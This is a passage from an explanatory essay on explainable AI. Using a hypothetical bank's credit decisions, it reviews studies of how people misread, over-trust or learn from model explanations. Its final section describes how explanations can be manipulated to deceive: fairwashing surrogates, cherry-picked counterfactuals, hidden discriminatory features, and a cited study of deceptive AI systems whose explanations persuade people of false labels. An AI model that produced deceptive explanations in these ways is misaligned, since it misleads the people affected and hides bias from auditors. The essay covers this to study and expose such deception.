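| Credit cards | −15 (has six) | −15 (has none) |
| Postcode | −10 | −10 |
| Income | +10 | +10 |
| Score, starting from 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Score with three cards | 70 | 70 |

B should close three credit card accounts and C should open three, but the bar for credit cards has the same length and direction in both charts. One interviewee reasoned that the factors with negative contributions must have had low values, and so "we need to increase them". That happens to be right for C, but it would lead B, who already has six cards, to apply for another.

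Xuan and colleagues may have wrongly accepted one inference that goes beyond what ICE curves show. To work out how Alex could reach 50, all nine interviewees added up the effects of changes on separate curves, and the researchers counted this as something the curves can support. Adding the effects works for the invented bank, whose model adds points together. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on another, so the sum may be wrong.

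The interview questions may also have contributed to some of the errors. Someone asked "Which three features had the biggest impact?" will normally assume the question has an answer, since people expect a cooperative speaker not to ask for something impossible. But this can't fully explain the errors, because participants in the study of disease predictions seldom chose "cannot infer" even though it was always an option.

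### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite such errors "leaky", a term borrowed from software. Programmers rely on abstractions, which let them use something without thinking about how it works. An abstraction leaks when someone can't use it correctly without knowing the details it hides. Similarly, an explanation leaks when readers can't tell what they can conclude from it without knowing how it was made.

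Whether an explanation leaves out something the reader needs depends on the reader's question. C can learn from the attribution alone that having no cards lowered the score by 15 points. But to learn whether to open or close accounts, C would have to know that the attribution only compares the present score with a reference applicant's. A reader who doesn't know this will invent some other rule, which may seem sensible. Every explanation has a limited scope, but the limit does no harm until someone draws a conclusion beyond it.

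To see whether more information would solve the interviewees' problems, Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations side by side on a dashboard, which now contained the answer to every question. Many interviewees still used their favourite explanation for everything, so missing information was not their only problem. One had ranked the factors from the ICE curves and, because the attribution seemed to agree, took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the attribution and relied on the ICE curves alone. The first interviewee never met a contradiction, so the process that Jacovi and colleagues recommend could not start.

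Next, the interviewees questioned a chatbot, which used a language model to choose a suitable explanation for each question. It often gave them the right information but never told them that their earlier interpretations were wrong. One person who believed that counterfactuals identify the most important factors still believed this after seeing an attribution. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't be used to rank factors and insisted on using them anyway.

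These are individual examples, and Xuan and colleagues don't report how many of the nine participants corrected themselves with the dashboard or the chatbot. The interviews therefore show that people can keep misreading an explanation after getting better information, but not how often this happens. Xuan and colleagues stopped recruiting at nine because the later interviews produced no new patterns.

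### Telling readers where an explanation stops

Xuan and colleagues then changed the chatbot. The new version, the Explanation Navigator, first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and supplies one that can. The idea comes partly from research on teaching, which suggests that students give up a misconception more readily if a text explains what is wrong with it and offers a correct alternative.

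The online experiment had 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI. Each saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. One group got only the explanation and a short note on what it conveys. A second group could also question a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's scope but never supplied another explanation. A third group used the full system. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones without any chatbot. Four questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

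| Questions answered correctly | Explanation and note only | Scope stated | Scope stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Without help, participants recognised very few of the unanswerable questions. On the attribution questions, they scored almost exactly what random answers would have, about 28%. On the ICE curve questions, they did worse than chance, which suggests they were confidently applying a wrong rule rather than guessing.

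This group had some warning. All participants were told in the introduction that the quiz would test whether the chart gave them enough information to answer, and the note described what the chart showed. These results suggest that correctly describing what an explanation covers does little to stop people from drawing conclusions beyond it, even though a lender might well consider such a note adequate disclosure.

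Stating what the explanation could *not* support helped considerably more, raising recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 percentage points for attributions and 18 for ICE curves. Even then, participants missed about half of these questions for attributions and almost two-thirds for ICE curves. Adding a suitable second explanation raised recognition by a further 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that comparing the two explanations helps readers see more clearly what each is for. Participants may also have had less reason to force an answer from the first explanation once they knew where to find one.

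### Did participants just learn to answer "cannot tell"?

After an average of about seven minutes with a chatbot that kept pointing out limits, participants might have started choosing "cannot tell" for everything. That would raise their scores on the unanswerable questions without improving their understanding.

The attribution results largely rule out the possibility that participants just became more cautious across the board. To raise their accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 28.7% to 65.7% that way, they would have had to switch about half of their wrong answers to "cannot tell". Switching the same share of their answers to the answerable questions would have lowered their accuracy on those from 67.6% to about 33%. It rose to 80.4% instead, so they must have become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

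The ICE results are less clear. With the full system, accuracy on the answerable questions rose by 13.4 points, but Xuan and colleagues report no such gain for the group that was only told the scope. Calculated from the overall scores, that group's accuracy on these questions was about 72%, compared with 76% for the group without a chatbot. This is consistent with a slight overuse of "cannot tell". The evidence is weak, though, because the same calculation does not reproduce the paper's overall scores for attributions.

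A more serious possibility is that the chatbot taught participants the answers to this kind of quiz. The instructions told the two chatbot groups to find out what the explanation can and cannot provide, and suggested questions very similar to those in the quiz, such as whether the chart applies only to this applicant. The chatbot's background material also included the misreadings from the interviews. Participants could have learned a short list of what an ICE curve can't do and checked the quiz questions against it.

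That would still be useful knowledge, and people did apply it to applicants they hadn't seen before. But this doesn't show that they would recognise a misreading that wasn't on the list, or think about scope at all without being told to. We also can't conclude much from the finding that 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbot went beyond the explanation in front of them, because they had been instructed to look for its limits.

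### Extra time and a missing group

The chatbot groups also took longer, about 16 minutes on average compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot, and had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant. Some of their advantage may come from looking at the explanations for longer and thinking about them harder. A fairer comparison would have given the group without a chatbot an equally long activity, such as answering practice questions about the chart. But time can hardly explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which finished within about half a minute of each other.

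No group in the study received a second explanation without a statement of scope. We therefore know that adding a second explanation works better than stating the scope alone, but we don't know whether the statement is still necessary when people get the second explanation. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because their first chatbot had worked that way and had not reliably corrected the interviewees. But the interviewees had already given their answers aloud and justified them to a researcher, which probably made them more reluctant to change their minds. A second explanation on its own might work better for people who haven't already committed to an answer.

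The online participants also didn't take a test before they used the chatbot, so the study can't show how many of them misread the explanation and then corrected themselves, and how many never formed the wrong idea. For a lender deciding what to print in a letter, preventing the misreading matters more than correcting it. The interviews are more relevant to someone like A, who has already read a misleading letter, and their results are less encouraging.

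All participants took the quiz straight after practising, so none of them had to remember anything for more than a few minutes. Applicants often need to remember an explanation for much longer. If A plans to reapply in twelve months, A must still know then that the advice about three cards assumed an unchanged income.

The chatbot also made mistakes. In a sample of 100 questions, it chose the right tool for 83, so some participants presumably got an unsuitable second explanation. The gains might have been larger with a more reliable system.

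With a printed letter, the bank has to choose which limit to mention before A can ask a question. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing all of an explanation's limits in advance, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. In their earlier study, they also considered it impractical to list everything an explanation leaves unspecified. But the bank could address the most likely misreading and add the fact the reader probably wants. B's letter might read: "Having six credit cards lowered your score by 15 points. This does not mean that fewer is always better, because having none would have lowered it by the same amount. With three cards, and nothing else changed, we would have approved you." No one has yet tested whether three printed sentences would work as well as a conversation.

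Lenders may not want to state the limits of their explanations. Participants whose chatbot told them only the scope of an attribution chart understood it better than participants who saw the same chart without a chatbot, but they rated it as less detailed. The rating recovered when the chatbot also gave a second explanation. A bank that stated the limits of its letters without filling the gaps could therefore expect customers to like the letters less, even though they understood them better.

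## How accurate and how detailed must an explanation be to help people?

In the disease-risk experiment, people misread explanations that matched the model exactly. Explanations of real models are rarely that exact, so developers compare methods by faithfulness scores and assume that readers will learn more from the higher-scoring ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with explanations that were wrong by a known amount.

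### Heatmaps that miss their target

The researchers showed 200 graduates in the UK and the US a series of wavy lines, each of which an AI had supposedly sorted into one of two classes. The lines were random except for a peak or valley added to one stretch, and this added feature alone determined the class. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one counted. A heatmap over the line, in the style of a feature attribution, marked the stretch that decided the class.

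One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the deciding stretch. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines and saw the true answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Researchers call this kind of test forward simulation and often treat success at it as evidence of understanding. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the line rose or fell there, so participants still had to work out the rule. Random guesses would be right half the time.

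| Heatmap's overlap with the deciding stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did clearly worse than those with correct ones. The result for 85% is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Between 70% and 55%, the average fell by only two points, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of ten or more. They suggest that there is a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But the 70% group scored only four points above guessing, so its average had little room to fall further.

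The averages also don't show how the scores were spread. With correct heatmaps, participants split into a group that predicted well and a group that did about as well as guessing, and 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 15. The less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out what was going on, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

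Even with a perfectly accurate heatmap, more than half of the readers scored below 16 out of 20. Some participants may have struggled with the format. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured regions, not the line underneath.

People could predict the AI's decisions well without describing its rule correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted well from correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Abstract patterns are hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning how the AI decided. Similarly, a loan officer could predict which applicants the bank will refuse but give them the wrong reasons.

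Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their performance. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although those two groups barely beat a coin toss. Participants' ratings rose with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and only modestly (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect). A bank with poor explanations would therefore learn less from surveying its customers than a bank with accurate ones.

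### What an artificial task gains and costs

Baer and colleagues generated both the lines and the answers without a real AI, so they knew exactly which stretch decided each case. Nobody knows this about a real neural network, which is why researchers normally have to estimate faithfulness. The artificial task also stopped people from relying on what they already knew. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog can usually guess that the model will answer "dog", however bad the heatmap is, but nobody has intuitions about a meaningless line. Because the heatmaps looked alike in all four groups, only their position could explain the differences.

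However, the percentages don't transfer to real explanations. An overlap of 85% isn't equivalent to 85% agreement between a surrogate and a model, or to a good score on a removal test, so a lender couldn't use these results to set a minimum score for LIME. Real attributions also have other kinds of errors, such as scattered noise or a consistent bias towards certain features. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% heatmap was merely useless or drew people away from the right place. The simulated AI was also never wrong, whereas a faithful explanation of a real model may describe a mistake.

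Experiments with real methods have found a weaker connection between accuracy and understanding. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods for images on 1,150 people and found that how much the methods helped varied widely across three realistic scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, participants learned from heatmaps shown with the model's answers, then had to predict its answers for new images. There was no clear link between a method's correctness score and how well people predicted the model's answers, and on some sets of images people did worse with the higher-scoring methods.

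Accuracy may still matter. The methods also differed in how much of the image they highlighted and how complicated they looked, and either difference could have outweighed a small advantage in accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that a heatmap in the wrong place can prevent understanding, but that the small differences in score developers often report are a poor guide to which method people will find more useful.

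### Good explanations for bad answers

A loan officer must be able to do more than predict the model's output, because the officer has to notice when the model is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which people made decisions with AI help and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong.

In one study, Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people, many of them birdwatchers, to identify the species in 12 photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI was wrong half the time. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or three photographs of similar birds. The researchers counted a sentence as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, and photographs as correct if all three showed that species. A correct explanation therefore fitted the AI's answer but did not necessarily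 show what led the AI to it.

Wrong explanations made people who knew little about birds less accurate. Their accuracy was about 49% with correct explanations, whether sentences or photographs, but 43% with wrong sentences and 37% with wrong photographs.

The experts' results were more surprising, because "wrong" photographs helped them resist the AI's mistakes. When an expert had been right and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the photographs were "wrong" (a mixture of species), but only 29% if they were "correct" (three matching photographs of the wrong species the AI had named). The matching photographs made the AI's mistake more convincing, while the mixture made experts less likely to accept it. Written explanations made no clear difference of this kind.

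The mixed photographs may also have been more informative. The researchers selected them by similarity in the image features extracted for the system, so a mixture could be a real sign that the system had trouble telling the species apart. A developer who showed only photographs of the predicted species to tidy up the explanation would have removed that sign.

Overreliance means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, discuss the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation for bad advice leads people to trust the advice more. At the bank, an explanation that neatly fits every refusal could therefore make loan officers worse at finding mistaken refusals. If the default attributed to A is someone else's, "refused because of a recent default" still sounds like an excellent reason. An officer would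 be more likely to catch the error if the explanation also gave the name and date of birth on the default record.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

Spitzer and colleagues studied a case where the AI was always right but its explanation could be wrong. In August 2024, they asked 160 people to tell apart three styles of architecture. The wrong explanations described another style's features that people could not easily rule out by looking at the picture. Participants then classified additional buildings without help.

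| Help during the main task | Correct with this help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

During the main task, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, but still did far better than people without help. They could follow the AI, which was always right. Baer and colleagues say the study shows that wrong explanations also harmed people's later performance. The figures point that way, but the nine-point gap between the last two groups in the later test was not statistically significant.

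The clearest lasting harm appeared when participants had to describe the styles in words. On a scale where 100 is a complete and correct description, people who had read wrong explanations averaged 55, compared with 62 for those who had seen only the AI's answers. So a wrong explanation may do little damage when people need only the answer and it is right. It matters more for someone who is supposed to learn from the explanation, such as a trainee loan officer who will later judge cases alone.

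### More detail, or the same detail in smaller portions

An explanation can be accurate and still contain too little, or so much that nobody reads it. An explanation is sound if it tells nothing but the truth about a system, and complete if it tells the whole truth. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied soundness and completeness separately in *Too much, too little, or just right?* and found that completeness mattered more. Adding certain kinds of information gave people a more accurate picture of the system and, surprisingly, made them more inclined to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading.

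The bank could tell B, "Your six credit cards lowered your score by exactly 15 points," or it could say, "Your credit cards and your postcode lowered your score by about the same amount." The second sentence is less sound, because the postcode lowered B's score by only 10 points, but it is more complete. If the finding of Kulesza and colleagues holds for loans, B would understand the bank better after reading the second sentence.

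The rough sentence is inaccurate in a different way from the displaced heatmaps that did so much damage in the experiment. It includes the right factors and gets an amount slightly wrong, whereas a displaced heatmap directs people partly to something that played no role. A letter that attributed the decision to B's length of employment, which this bank doesn't score, would be closer to the heatmaps. A single faithfulness score can treat both errors alike, although B could still act sensibly on the rough sentence and would waste time acting on the letter.

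In later work, Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user. One way to do this is to let people open the details gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares short summaries with detailed explanations of a system's training data. People who could open the details step by step took in significantly more content than people who read summaries, yet reported about as much mental effort. People who saw all the details at once did not consistently produce better critiques than those who had only a summary.

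Participants found the summaries comfortable, but that didn't make them adequate. Asking readers what they prefer is therefore an unreliable way to choose the length of an explanation. The finding also complicates the American regulator's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A fifth reason may well be too much in a single paragraph, but perhaps not on a second page that A can consult when preparing a complaint.

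Detail can only help people who read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study of a decision support system in which the researchers assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found when they analysed the data that this was wrong. A longer explanation may therefore show no benefit in a study because participants didn't read it, even if reading it would have helped them.

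### How much could an explanation add?

Most people want an explanation to help them decide something, but explanations have a disappointing record of improving decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who decided alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but the study found no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved them further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and the explanations did not significantly change that. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis of 370 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which also found no significant improvement from explanations.

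A result like this could mean that the explanations were bad, that people used them badly, or that there was nothing for them to add. Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these possibilities. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state of the world, and always takes the best action given that knowledge. The average result this person would achieve with information $V$ is

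$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]$$

where $v$ is the information in a particular case, $a$ is an action, $s$ is the true state of affairs and $u(a,s)$ is how good the action is in that state. From this they derive three quantities:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing \qquad \Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A^H} \qquad \Delta_{\text{behav}} = B - B_{\neg E}$$

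The first is the most that anyone could gain by using all the facts of each case, $X$, instead of treating every case alike. The second is how much of this gain remains after accounting for the information already in people's unaided decisions, $A^H$. The third is the actual difference the explanation makes, measured by comparing people's average results with it ($B$) and without it ($B_{\neg E}$).

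Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 refusals, 20 of which are mistakes based on another person's default. An officer who upheld every refusal without opening a file would be right 80 times. The files contain enough clues to identify 15 of the 20 mistakes, so an ideal officer would be right 95 times. Real officers working without help find 10 of the mistakes and never reverse a sound refusal, so they are right 90 times.

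The first quantity is then 95 − 80 = 15, which suggests that an explanation could help a lot. But the second is only 95 − 90 = 5, because the officers already find most of what the files reveal. If an explanation raises their result to 92, its actual benefit is two decisions in 100, or two-fifths of what was possible. No explanation based on the same files could help them find the last five mistakes.

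By the same reasoning, an ideal decision-maker who already has the facts of the case learns nothing from an explanation, because it is calculated from those facts and the model's output. Explanations can help only because people fail to extract everything from the facts in front of them. This argument applies better to the loan officer, who has the whole file, than to A. The ideal decision-maker already knows how the facts relate to the right answer, but A doesn't know how the bank scores credit cards, so a sentence about them tells A something new.

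The calculated maximum can be too low when people have information that isn't in the model's inputs. An officer who has seen a letter confirming A's promotion, for example, could beat it. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether people's own decisions contain information beyond those inputs, and raise the maximum if they do. With text or images, they first have to group similar cases, because otherwise almost every case would be unique and the ideal decision-maker would appear perfect. Their estimates therefore depend partly on how they group the cases.

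### Reviews of books, beer and hotels

Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from two earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge, with an AI's help, whether book and beer reviews were positive. Some saw only the AI's confidence in its answer. Others also saw an explanation of the more likely answer, explanations of both answers, a version that switched between these two, or an explanation written by experts. None of these explanations changed people's accuracy by more than about two percentage points, and for the beer reviews, explaining both answers slightly lowered it.

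According to the reanalysis, this was predictable because nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what was already in people's unaided decisions. Most people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it, so a more faithful or more detailed explanation would probably have made little difference.

An average effect near zero can also hide harm. Spitzer and colleagues, citing Bansal and colleagues, warn that people may fixate on an explanation and misunderstand the case. Baer and colleagues note that in several studies explanations made people follow an AI more often whether or not it was right, although other studies found less overreliance. If an explanation leads a loan officer to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, the officer's accuracy stays the same, but four applicants get wrong decisions that the officer would otherwise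 have avoided.

In the other experiment, Lai and Tan had people try to spot fake hotel reviews. People do this badly without help, so explanations had much more room to improve their accuracy. People who saw words highlighted by LIME were right 10 percentage points more often than those who had no explanation, and people who saw similar reviews were right 8 points more often.

But people who saw randomly highlighted words still gained 7 points. Random highlighting doesn't indicate whether a review is fake, so something else must have helped, perhaps that people read the reviews more carefully. Researchers who compared LIME only with no explanation would have credited it with the whole 10-point gain. The margins of error overlap, so the true advantage of accurate over random highlighting could be larger or smaller than three points, and this experiment alone can't show how much of the benefit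 depended on highlighting the right words.

### When the information is there but people don't use it

A third test by Guo and colleagues bears on how long an explanation should be. They trained two language models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. Participants had to decide which kind of model had produced an output. The explanations listed between one and five features of the model's internal activity, in order of importance. The first three features contained almost all the information that an ideal decision-maker could use.

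The actual decision-makers nevertheless kept improving with more features. They gained nothing from one or two, 2 percentage points from three, 3 from four and 4 from five. Guo and colleagues conclude that they were not using all the information in the first three, and suggest training as a remedy. But a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human decision-makers in this test, so we don't know whether people would also benefit from the extra features or just stop reading.

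If people do behave this way, the shortest explanation that contains all the necessary information is not always the best one. The two factors in A's notice logically guarantee a refusal. An ideal reader who also had the points table could work out that either factor could be fixed on its own, so the notice would not need to say so. A real applicant with the table might still need to be told, because few people would do the arithmetic.

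### The same omission, three different costs

We can now work out how much an omission harms each person who uses an explanation. In the earlier group of 1,000 applicants, the bank refuses 50 only because of their postcode. We will assume that the bank leaves something out of an otherwise complete account of its model.

| What the bank leaves out | Predicting its decisions | Catching its errors | B's next application |
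|---|---|---|---|
| The postcode deduction | Wrong for 50 of 1,000 applicants | If the deduction is a mistake, all 50 wrongful refusals stay hidden | No cost, if B closes three card accounts |
| The number of points for each factor | Many cases near the pass mark become guesswork | A false record is still visible, but a wrong number of points isn't | B can't tell that one change is enough |

Leaving out the postcode mainly hurts an auditor who is looking for that error. If the explanation leaves out the points instead, B learns that the postcode counted and could complain about it, but can no longer work out what to do next.

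The experiments suggest that the harm from inaccuracy varies just as much from task to task. People who have to predict what a model will do need the explanation to name the right factors, and they may lose nearly all the benefit when some of the factors it names are wrong. People who follow an AI that is right lose little from a wrong explanation until they have to work without the AI. People who are supposed to catch errors need an explanation that is accurate and also shows them something that looks out of place when the AI is wrong. The photographs of mixed species did this for the birdwatchers, and a stranger's date of birth on the default record could do it for the loan officer.

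## Can a partial explanation be used to deceive?

In these experiments, researchers made explanations wrong on purpose to see what would happen. A company might also prefer a misleading explanation. B's letter would read the same whether the bank left out the postcode because its software happened to pick the credit cards or because a manager didn't want B to find out.

Researchers call the unintended harms of explanations "explainability pitfalls". *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) uses the term for unwanted effects found in studies of how people use explanations. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) lists three forms of intended deception: fabrication, concealment and manipulation. The bank would be fabricating an explanation if it blamed "employment stability", which its model doesn't use. It would be concealing information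 if it left out the postcode to avoid a complaint, and presumably manipulating the explanation if it adjusted the method until it got a convenient answer.

Tekkesinoglu also describes a grey area in which people know the limits of a method and ignore or exploit them. Suppose the bank's system compares applicants with those who only just passed. A developer notices that this keeps the postcode out of most letters, but doesn't change the setting. Nobody set out to deceive B, and an auditor would struggle to prove bad faith because American regulators accept that comparison. Safeguards that depend on proving a motive would miss such cases.

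### Choosing among true explanations

A provider can deceive without writing anything false because there are usually many true explanations to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares the counterfactuals that different methods produced for one person in an Australian credit dataset whom a model had refused credit. One method changed only the entry for the person's bank account, another changed only "other investments", and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching methods, a lender could put any feature into the explanation.

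A lender can also keep the same method and change its settings. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, lets its user list the features that may appear. If the lender leaves race off the list, no counterfactual will mention it. Other methods use random numbers and give different results each time, so the lender can rerun them until it gets an explanation it likes. According to research that Goethals and colleagues cite, most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference, so an odd choice is weak evidence of dishonesty.

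The invented bank could send B only the counterfactual about income. It could do something similar for all 50 applicants in the earlier example whom it refused only because of their postcode. Each of them also has either a recent default or an unfavourable number of cards, and would have passed without that problem, so all 50 could get a true letter that never mentions the postcode.

Hiding discrimination is the best-studied motive for deceptive explanations, but Goethals and colleagues describe others. A recruiter could tell an applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and advertise a Python course beside the explanation. A company could also give easy advice to the customers it wants and discouraging advice to the rest. For example, a bank might tell some applicants to close three accounts and tell others with identical scores to double their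 income. The model would have treated both groups alike, but the second group would be less likely to get a loan next time.

### A surrogate that looks fairer than the model

A company that has to explain its whole model can search for a flattering surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program, LaundryML, that does this automatically. It looks for short lists of if-then rules that make the following sum small:

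$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the rules give a favourable answer. $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much fairness and brevity count. The program produces many candidates, and the company picks one.

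On census data, the original model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The rule list that Aïvodji and colleagues chose to explain the model agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. When they ran an auditing tool on both, gender was the second most influential feature in the model and the least influential in the rule list. An auditor who examined only the rule list would have found little wrong. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list, but the two agreed on only 74.8% of people. A critic could reasonably reject an explanation that gets the model's prediction wrong for about a quarter of people.

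Explaining one decision at a time gave the company even more freedom. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had put in the low-income class, the program found a rule list with no unfairness among similar people. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the rules only had to match the model's answer for the woman herself, so a rule that put everyone in the low-income class would also pass.

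In preliminary tests, the rule lists for groups matched the model's decisions slightly less often for people outside the group they were meant to satisfy. So if more people join a complaint, the company's explanation may start to fail. A consumer organisation that collected refusals from many applicants would be more likely to notice this than B would alone.

### Law students and a biased bail model

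Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether flattering surrogates change what people think of a model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had previously failed to appear in court.

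The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. They also built three rule lists that imitated it. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
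|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with both wanted facts, without race and gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the jump from about 10% to 70% is harder to dismiss. Leaving out race and gender therefore caused most of the damage, even without adding the facts students hoped to see. The students' written reasons also mainly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

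High agreement offered no protection, and Lakkaraju and Bastani show mathematically when to expect this. Call a set of rules acceptable if it uses the facts people want and avoids the ones they forbid. An acceptable but misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model exists whenever

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. The restriction error $\epsilon_R$ is how often the closest acceptable model disagrees with the real one, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from explaining that substitute with only acceptable rules. Users will tolerate disagreement of at most $\epsilon_+$. If $L(E,B)$, $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are each 1%, the left side is 4%, so anyone who tolerates 5% can be fooled. Usually $\epsilon_R$ matters most, and it is small when other facts reveal the forbidden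 one, as a postcode may reveal race.

### How easily people go along with it

The law students had no way to check what they read, but the participants in *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) could see the relevant facts. The 50 participants looked at maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. They chose a route, a program recommended one that was usually longer, and they chose again. A shopkeeper might pay for such a program to send drivers past the shop.

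Only six participants kept their first choice every time. Two kinds of explanation each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. One compared the recommended route only with slower ones. The other was a long text about traffic lights and topography that was true but useless, much like a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no useful content. Explanations based on formulas changed choices 15% of the time, and those based on flattery did so 18% of the time.

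The selective comparison is the closest to B's letter. It can contain only true statements and still deceive by leaving out the better option. But the participants could see the faster route on the map, whereas B can't see the effect of the postcode. The stakes were also low, since a bad choice added only a few minutes to an imaginary trip.

Masters and colleagues then tried a program that made equally bad recommendations without an explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. This suggests that a plain layout helps, but the program differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell how much the table contributed.

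*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 people. Here too, explanations made deception more effective: people were more persuaded by false labels on news headlines when deceptive explanations came with them. The deceptive explanations were even more persuasive than honest ones, but people found them less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. Checking the logic would not help B, because "you would have been approved with a higher income" contains no faulty reasoning.

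Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, found that people had a slight ability to notice false labels. Participants saw film reviews that a program had labelled positive or negative, with highlighted words as the explanation. Sometimes the researchers reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the false one. After removing careless respondents, they had 3,500 answers from 140 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the label was correct averaged 3.74 with the original labels and 3.58 with reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, even though every participant could read the reviews.

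### When the provider and the recipient want different things

If readers can't protect themselves, it matters who chooses the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. When developers look for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation, and having many to choose from helps. In an adversarial context, a bank that expects B to contest a refusal has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. Repeated contact can keep human experts honest, because people stop trusting an expert whose explanations turn out to be wrong, but B may deal with the bank only once.

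Researchers have identified four choices that let a provider influence a post-hoc explanation, one produced by a separate method after the decision: the method, its settings, the model and the reference data that a person is compared with. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals (changes to the features that would have changed the decision) for every person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. In a small constructed example, changing only the reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another for the same model and person.

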